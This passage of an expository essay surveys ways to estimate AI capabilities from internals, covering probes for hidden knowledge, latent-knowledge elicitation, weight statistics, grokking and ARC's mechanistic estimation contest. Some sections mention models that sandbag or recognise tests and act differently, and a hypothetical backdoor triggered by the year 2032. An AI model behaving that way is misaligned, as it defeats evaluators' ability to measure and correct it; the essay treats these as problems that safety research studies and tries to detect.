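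An Elo rating can't represent this, because it uses a single number per player to predict every result. A program that wins 56% of its games against an opponent should be rated about 42 points higher. By that measure, the last attacker is stronger than KataGo, although it wins by exploiting one kind of mistake and would not do well against good human players. KataGo's high rating accurately summarizes its games against ordinary opponents, but it doesn't show that a person who knows the trick could beat KataGo.

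If researchers calibrated an internal reading against ratings, it would miss the same weakness that the ratings miss. They might find the mechanism KataGo uses to judge whether a group is safe, confirm that it works in thousands of positions from normal games, and see that it is more accurate in stronger programs. Large rings are rare in normal games, so none of this would reveal that the mechanism fails on them.

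Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an opponent to play against KataGo. They examined KataGo's activations on ring-shaped and ordinary groups only in a later version of their paper, when they already knew which positions to compare. Inspecting the network could in principle have revealed the weakness before any opponent exploited it, but someone would have had to think of testing the network on ring-shaped groups.

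## Knowledge in language models that their answers do not show

In puzzles where Leela, the chess network, played a wrong move, it had often computed the right one. Language models may likewise contain facts that do not appear in their answers. Premise 3 of the argument for mechanism-based estimates would be much more plausible if researchers could read such facts from a model's activations without already knowing the answers.

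### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers to a question. They give every answer a score, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

K = (pairs in the right order) / (all pairs)

The score can be external, using only the probabilities that the model outputs, or internal, using its activations as well. Suppose a question has 3 correct answers, such as different spellings of one name, and 5 incorrect ones. That makes 15 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. If the internal score ranks the correct answer higher in 12 pairs, the internal K is 12/15, or 0.80. If the best external score does so in 9, the external K is 0.60. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge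 when an internal score's K, averaged over many facts, is clearly higher than that of every external score.

Researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model marked them against the known answer. The internal score came from a probe that read the model's activations after it had processed a question and a proposed answer. The probe outperformed every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40% of the external score, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

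One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its K was 1. The best external score had a K of 0.625.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe can only rank answers, not generate them, so Gekhman and colleagues could discover this only because they knew the correct answer and added it to the list. When they picked the answer the probe ranked highest among the model's own 1,000, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32% when the list always included the correct answer.

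The comparison with wrong answers is important to K. *LUMOS* (2026) instead reports a probe's average score on correct answers, so a probe that gave every answer 0.9 would look excellent even though it couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

### What the output probabilities already show

Some knowledge is missing from a model's text but easy to find in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were invalid, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is a ranking score like K, but it is calculated across all the questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than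 a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The model's output probabilities were nearly as informative as the probe. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but the gap was usually larger for valid conclusions, which gave an AUC of 0.89. Suppose the gap is typically 6 points for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. The model says "yes" to both, but moving the cut-off from 0 to 5 separates them. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the output probabilities' AUC.

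Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. But a badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. The two studies also used different tasks, and recalling an obscure record label may differ from checking a logical step. Still, internal readings are worth using only if they outperform both the output probabilities and the text.

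Predictions from activations should also be more accurate than predictions from simple features of the text. When models had to write the conclusions themselves, ten such features, including length and whether the text looked complete, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95 for a 4-billion-parameter model, while the activations reached 0.82. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text alone.

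### Predicting success before the answer

A reading taken before the model answers can't rely on clues in the answer. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the end of each question. They averaged these separately for questions the model went on to get right and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They trained it on trivia questions and then tried it on other subjects, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters:

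| Test questions | AUC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe worked on most short questions but was little better than guessing on multi-step word problems. On trivia, a predictor that used only the question's text did slightly better than the probe for five of the six models. On the other factual subjects, the text predictor usually did worse than the probe, so the activations contained useful information that the text predictor did not capture.

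Probes do better on mathematics if researchers train them on mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether the majority of a model's five answers would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUC was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length, although the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92%. A more flexible probe reached an AUC of 0.76 at the highest reasoning setting, but it was much worse than the simple probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. The simple probe's AUC probably fell partly because a long chain of thought can change the outcome after researchers take the reading. This is a problem for measuring the strongest current systems, which often reason at length.

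These probes may also pick up information about the question more than about the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer the same question correctly. This usually worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. They both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

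The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small advantage for facts, of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC when the comparison included a larger model, but none for mathematics. A probe that mainly detects which questions are hard for models in general would be least useful for a new system that can solve questions other models can't.

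Probes can work poorly on new subjects even when they read a finished answer. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions and tested each probe on the other sets. Probes for general factual recall worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly didn't transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions had AUCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three others.

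The two studies differ on whether training on several subjects helps. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised one model's AUC by about 0.3, but Azizian and colleagues still found substantial losses on any subject they had left out. An ability that people can't check would also be a left-out subject, because nobody could label examples of it.

### The truth or what people believe

People usually supply the labels for a probe, so it may learn to detect what people believe. Suppose doctors label 10,000 medical statements as true or false, and every label is correct. "True" and "what doctors believe" then fit the data equally well, so the labels don't determine which one the probe learns to detect. If some labels are wrong, "what doctors believe" fits better. The difference matters in cases like Manheim's drug, which would work although the textbooks advise against it. A probe for medical opinion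 would wrongly give "this drug works" a low score.

Language models very likely represent human opinion, since it helps in predicting what people write. They also represent what people find difficult. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on competition problems to predict both difficulty scores based on students' results and the models' success rates. The probes predicted human difficulty better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more of the problems that students found hard, but human difficulty could still be predicted just as well from its activations.

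### From easy questions to hard ones

One way to avoid mistaken labels is to train a probe only on questions that people can answer with confidence and apply it to harder ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this on models they had trained to judge statements correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice but make systematic errors if it contained the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for instance, a model would accept a sum only if the first digit of the result was one too high, as in 23 + 34 = 67.

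The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. They tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt, and calculated

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average AUC of probes trained to reproduce Bob's errors, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of probes trained on correct answers to hard questions, 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the difference, or an AUC of just under 0.8. Methods like this might therefore help testers notice when a model underperforms in a test.

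This is good evidence that a probe can follow the truth when the model's output doesn't, but weaker evidence that it can do so when *people* are wrong, because the training labels were all correct and the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions too. Mallen and colleagues explain that they had little choice, because if they had used questions that defeat human experts, they would have had no correct answers to judge the probes against.

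Easy training examples can also improve a model's answers directly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that as few as ten easy examples could bring out correct answers to hard questions. The largest difficulty gap it tested was between third-grade and college-level science. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that other researchers have had better results with hard training data. It also criticises earlier studies for sorting questions only into "easy" and "hard", and estimates difficulty on a finer scale from the responses of thousands of language models. That scale depends on scored answers, so it can't show how much harder a question is than the ones people can mark.

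Probes sometimes fail on questions that are no harder than the ones they were trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with a "not" added. In some early layers, the probes were nearly perfect on the original statements but scored almost every true negated statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, they worked well on both kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Researchers can correct such failures when they know which statements are true. On questions nobody can answer, they might be unable to tell a probe that scores false statements above true ones from a probe that works.

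### Readings without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. Their method turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the activations for each version and gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that it is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible across all the pairs:

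loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe for being undecided. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. A probe that always answers 0.5 is consistent, but the second term gives it a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer incorrectly.

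The method divides the answers into two groups without showing which group is true, so it still needs a little outside help. Its main weakness is that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the formula perfectly, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for all others. Its loss would be zero, although it contains no information about the answers.

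Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They tested probes meant to detect whether a film review was positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many probes detected the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, whether or not it was right, so training a probe without human labels does not prevent it from picking up human opinions.

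Despite the proof, a label-free probe may still find truth if truth is the most prominent property in a set of questions. Later work has tried to make this more likely. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks the original method but accepts that any yes-or-no variable should satisfy the consistency rule.

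These problems remain unsolved. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods and a probe trained on easy questions under three difficult conditions:

- Another feature stood out more than truth. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
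- Nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as when 99% of a set of computer commands are safe.
- Some questions had no definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions and wanted the methods to be confident only about the mathematics.

No method was reliable under any of the three conditions. Combining label-free methods with easy training questions, or combining the results of several label-free probes, helped only partly. Tasks that people can't check may well meet all three conditions, and people would find it hard to tell whether they do.

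### Better than people, but still checkable

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of any of this work to reaching an ability beyond our own, and it uses a model's output probabilities, not its activations. The researchers had a model label its own training examples. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and in which the model can predict each label from the others. They then train the model on those labels.

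In one test, the model saw two blog posts and had to choose the one written by a man. It was right 80% of the time, matching a model trained on the correct labels. Five human annotators averaged about 60%. The method also matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so it didn't just repeat popular beliefs. But it did no better than guessing when poems counted as "good" if they mentioned the sun, a rule the model wasn't told, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality.

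In the blog experiment, Wen and colleagues got better-than-human judgments from a model without using human labels. People could still check the judgments because the bloggers had stated their gender. The result is an example of elicitation rather than a mechanism-based estimate, since Wen and colleagues had to score the model's answers to learn that 80% were right.

Internal readings have so far revealed knowledge of facts, judgments about whether a statement is true or follows from others, and a model's chance of success on fairly short problems. None of the studies measured an ability that people couldn't check by other means. The readings also show little about how far an ability extends. K is an amount, but it can't exceed 1, so a model that ranked every answer correctly would saturate it, as a perfect score saturates a benchmark.

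Premise 3 is therefore plausible for some factual knowledge, but nobody has shown that it holds where human judgment fails. Medical scans would allow a direct test of whether a probe has learned the truth or human opinion. Researchers could train a probe on an AI system's activations for scans that doctors find easy, then apply it to 200 older scans where later follow-up of the patients showed that the doctors were wrong. If the probe matched the follow-up on 160 of these scans, it would have learned something better than the doctors' opinion. If it matched the doctors on 160, its high accuracy on the easy scans would have been misleading.

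## Estimating performance from the weights alone

To use a probe, researchers still have to run the network on questions. Other methods try to estimate how well a network performs from its weights, ideally without running it. Some researchers look for statistical patterns in the weights of accurate networks. Others work out how a network computes its answers and use that to calculate how often it will be right.

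### Patterns in the weights of accurate networks

Each layer of a network has a weight matrix W, a grid of numbers that multiplies the incoming activations. The eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. In many trained networks, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls roughly as λ^(−α). Eigenvalues twice as large are then a quarter as common if α is 2, and a sixteenth as common if α is 4.

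Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, compared measures of this kind, computed without any training or test data, with the reported accuracy of hundreds of public models. Measures of the overall size of the weights correlated well with accuracy among well-trained models, but often failed to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. The power-law exponent α correlated better with accuracy and was better at distinguishing the two groups. Lower values of α generally went with higher accuracy.

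*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) fitted predictors to 120,000 small image-recognition networks. Using only simple statistics of the weights, the predictors accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the networks' accuracy. They could also rank networks trained on a set of images not used in the fitting.

These results meet the definition of a mechanism-based estimate, since nobody has to score the new network's answers. But the researchers learned what the patterns mean from networks whose accuracy they already knew. For a skill that nobody can score, they would have no accuracy figures to match against α. The patterns may also reflect more about how well the training went than about what the network learned. If doctors mislabelled a tenth of the scans in a training set, a network could learn their mistakes well and have weights that look excellent.

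The local learning coefficient measures the complexity of what a network has learned. Some small changes to a trained network's weights raise its error by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region containing these changes shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient (not one of the eigenvalues above). The coefficient is lower when fewer details of the weights matter. For example, if a network has two weights, x and y, and its error is x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is x² and y makes no difference, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½.

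The coefficient cannot be calculated from the weights alone, because the calculation also requires data and a measure of error. It also does not measure skill. A network that had memorised a long list of random answers could have a high coefficient and no useful ability.

### An algorithm that forms before accuracy improves

Researchers can say much more about a network when they know its algorithm. The best-known case is a small network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it to do clock arithmetic, adding numbers on a dial with 113 positions, using about 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised the answers to those pairs but got nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to almost 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

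Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a frequency of the form 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. To add a and b, it uses identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as well, so it adds the scores from several frequencies.

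The researchers then tested saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured the error using only the part of the output that came from these frequencies. This error began to fall well before accuracy on the unseen pairs improved. When they instead removed this part, the error on the training pairs rose over the same period, because the network was relying less on memorised answers. These two "progress measures" showed the ability forming gradually while accuracy on the unseen pairs barely changed.

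This is an encouraging example of an internal measure that revealed an ability before a test did. But the researchers needed the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for, so they could not have predicted the jump the first time. They also calculated both progress measures by comparing modified outputs with the right answers, so the measures still depended on an answer key, which is easy to produce for sums.

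### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used their understanding of a network to prove a minimum for its accuracy. They worked with 151 tiny transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Each had one layer and had learned to output the largest number in a short list.

One way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, this would take 64⁴ runs, or nearly 17 million. Suppose researchers know that the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it. In a simplified version of the proof, they could then check just the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, to see whether the larger number in each pair gets enough extra attention.

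*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method. Researchers turn their explanation E into a program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The program has to use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a poor explanation makes the bound weak but not false. If a network's true accuracy is 99%, a good explanation might give a bound of 95% and a poor one only 60%.

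Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared them on these networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The tightness of a bound can therefore serve as a single score for an explanation, which the standards of Lee and colleagues and of Barez and colleagues do not provide.

The main obstacle was that small, unexplained errors add up. Suppose ten parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1. A proof has to allow for all ten errors pushing in the same direction, for a total of 1.0. If the errors were independent and equally likely to push either way, the total would usually be around 0.3. In a network with millions of such parts, the worst-case total would be so large that the proof would guarantee almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle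 for estimates of the typical case.

### Estimating an event too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, is trying to develop ways to estimate performance from the weights alone. Its main concern is AI systems that behave well in almost every situation but do something catastrophic in a few. Testers usually estimate how often a system does something by running it on many random inputs. If a catastrophe happens on one in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it.

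ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowledge of a system's structure could help. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three separate conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If researchers can tell from the internals that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

They can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total, whereas plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see a single catastrophe.

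These sample sizes are only just large enough. With a million samples per condition, each condition would occur once on average, and researchers would have a 75% chance of missing at least one and getting an estimate of zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth and would still require only a tiny fraction of the samples that plain sampling needs.

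The estimate depends much more on whether the conditions are independent. If the third condition always holds when the first two do, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. Samples of each condition taken separately would look the same in either case.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that understanding a network's structure should always let us do at least as well as sampling. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for every kind of network M there is an estimator G, and that for every set of weights θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than the weights themselves, with which G satisfies three conditions:

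- G takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs, where ε sets the precision.
- G is at least as accurate as the average of 1/ε² random samples.
- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the result from the network's structure.

If ε is 0.01, for example, G has as much time as 10,000 runs would take, and its squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of the network's output.

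The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. To close it, ARC split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must predict the average output for a randomly chosen context, and a short explanation has no room for a separate answer to every context. In symbols, the accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

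Here E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and remainders, and Var_x is the variance over remainders.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million combinations, and a rough analysis of its structure predicts an average output of 0. Researchers then run the network on 100 combinations and get 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would update only the 100 tested combinations and estimate about 0.0001.

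If the network does always return 1, the second estimate is badly wrong. ARC argues that there must then be a short explanation of why it always returns 1, and that the estimator should change its estimate only when it receives that explanation. This rule seems needlessly strict for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for an AI system that might recognise a test, because its behaviour on tested inputs could be a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs.

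ARC also explains why it hopes only to match sampling in general. For example, a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs might output 1 on 49% of the possible input combinations when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten inputs matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer. But if it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

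If the principle were true, it would be very useful for measuring capabilities. It would let researchers estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy. Nobody can do this now, but by the end of 2025 ARC had matched the performance of sampling on simpler problems with random inputs, including the permanent of a random grid of +1s and −1s.

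### A method for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to neural networks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The MLPs in the paper had random weights, as networks do before training. The task was to use a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs from a normal distribution.

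The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of following individual inputs:

1. It starts with the inputs. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and none are correlated.
2. At a weight matrix, it calculates the means, variances and correlations of the weighted sums.
3. At the activation function, it updates these statistics again. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it changes the shape of the distribution. The method approximates ReLU with a series of Hermite polynomials, which are easy to average over a normal distribution.
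4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer and reports the mean at the output.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4. The weighted sum has a mean of 0, a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. After ReLU, its average is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average from 10,000 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.03.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a normal distribution. The method therefore tracks cumulants, statistics that begin with the mean (first order) and the variances and covariances (second order). Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, including lopsidedness that appears only when three neurons are considered together. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how far the activations are from normal.

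The highest order of cumulant tracked, K, determines how accurate the estimate is and how much computation it takes. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where the width n is the number of neurons per layer. At third order, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. But a layer of 256 neurons has nearly 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordered combination of three neurons. Wu and colleagues found a way to store them as products of smaller grids, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of about n.

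They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, this version reaches a small squared error ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method is therefore faster than sampling once the layers are wide enough, though the proof doesn't establish how wide that is.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same amount of arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

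The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the end of a four-layer network so that its average output was the probability that a number exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the third-order method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with that many runs would have had only a 1% chance of producing such an event even once.

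These results show that researchers can sometimes predict what a network does more accurately by analysing its weights than by running it. However, these networks were random, so they had no abilities to measure. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as a network stops being random.

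### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve on this method. Contestants wrote programs that took the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of its final layer within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling. ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

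The organisers changed the networks in each round:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | Methods that did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Variants of ARC's method combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variants of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Variants of ARC's method, in one contestant's tests |

Phase 1 did not turn out as ARC expected. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that ARC's third-order method improved on a simpler version by a factor of 46 with four layers but only 1.3 with 32. Small errors in each layer's mean carried through to the end. Several teams did better than ARC's method by running the network on 66,048 inputs, spaced to cover the possibilities more evenly than random ones would.

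According to an update to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one team found a mechanistic method with 77% less error than the third-order method, using a compressed description of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spaced samples. The survey covers only methods that teams chose to publish, and it was written using a language model to help digest them, so it may be missing better ones.

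AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 so that methods like ARC's could compete. *Everything we tried* (2026), by the contestant 504aldo, reported that mechanistic methods were now about 200 times better than the kinds of sampling that had won Phase 1. ARC's third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget on networks of this size. 504aldo's program, which Claude wrote under the contestant's direction, used about a quarter of the budget and ranked around tenth in September.

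The reversal fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the error grows with (depth ÷ width)ᴷ. The ratio of depth to width was eight times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, so the error at third order (K = 3) should be about 8³, or 512, times smaller. The Phase 2 ratio was also the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had originally beaten sampling. The contest therefore supports the claim that mechanistic estimates work well for wide, shallow random networks, but not that they outperform sampling on random networks in general.

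### Trained networks

The main obstacle is that trained networks have structure that random ones lack. In a wide random network, many small influences combine to make each neuron's activity nearly normally distributed, so the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make particular higher-order combinations important. For example, a model might do something only when a particular name, date and place appear together. A method that tracks only pairs of neurons could miss this, and there are too many combinations of ten neurons to track them all.

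ARC hopes to solve this by giving the estimator "advice" that specifies which combinations to track. A second program would monitor the network's training and update the advice after every step. ARC would accept a method that doubled the cost of training, which it considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. In 2025, it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights had been trained. These networks are much simpler than language models, which have many layers whose weights are all trained.

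It isn't clear what the advice should look like. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, uses AlphaZero as an example. Because AlphaZero learned without human games, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could recreate its weights. In principle, this program describes all of the network's structure. But it would take as long to run as the original training, and we would still have to work out how well the network plays. The account suggests adding longer programs that run faster, but says ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

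Earlier experiments on trained language models favoured methods that search for inputs. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes tests on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. The researchers wanted to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next word, such as "tree", when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

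The best method based on internals split the activations in the model's final layer into two parts and assumed they were independent. It could then pair every first part with every second part, turning 1,000 runs into a million artificial ones. This did much better than plain sampling. But the most accurate methods used importance sampling, in which researchers choose inputs that make the event more likely and then correct the estimate for that choice.

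The contest's organisers avoided trained networks partly because they thought mechanistic methods would struggle to beat a statistical predictor. If contestants knew how the networks had been trained, they could have trained many similar ones, measured their outputs and fitted a predictor to the weights, much as researchers did with the 120,000 image networks. Such a predictor would estimate ordinary performance with little computation, but it would assume that the next network resembles the earlier ones, and ARC wants to avoid that assumption.

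### Real inputs and obscured weights

Wu and colleagues' method also requires knowing the exact distribution of the inputs, but no formula describes everything people might type into a chatbot. ARC plans to learn the distribution from examples and then analyse the model's response to it mechanistically. For instance, if the inputs followed a normal distribution with an unknown mean, researchers could estimate the mean from a sample and calculate the rest.

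This still depends on samples of the data, but ARC distinguishes between data and models. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the questions people ask in this way. That distinction is reasonable for ordinary use but weaker for misuse, where people search for unusual inputs that bring out a dangerous ability.

A more fundamental problem is that someone could scramble a network's weights. Most cryptographers believe that a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which would rewrite a program so that nobody could efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone did this to a neural network, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC again proposes watching the training, so that the estimator can record each structure as it forms.

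Outside evaluators often see only a model's outputs, so they would find this difficult. Even access to the finished weights would not be enough for ARC's approach, which needs a record of training. A developer would have to produce the explanation while training the model, or let the evaluators do so.

### What to write in place of the score

If these obstacles could be overcome, mechanistic estimates would be most valuable for setting upper bounds on performance at tasks that people can score. Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts on a dangerous chemistry problem and the model never solves it. One prompt in 10 million might still work. An estimator could calculate the probability of success over a broad range of prompts, including ones nobody had tried. The model also couldn't detect the test and underperform in response, because nobody would be running the model.

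Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally unless it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might never write fake news articles good enough to convince it. But an estimator might find three neurons that detect different signs of the date and work out what would happen if all three were active, without needing articles that activate them together.

The estimator would still need a rule for deciding which outputs count as successes. Every result so far had one: labelled pictures for the image networks, correct sums for the clock-arithmetic network, and, for finding the largest number in a list, a simple program that can compute the answer. ARC says its plan requires such a rule, in the form of a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps the resulting states of the world.

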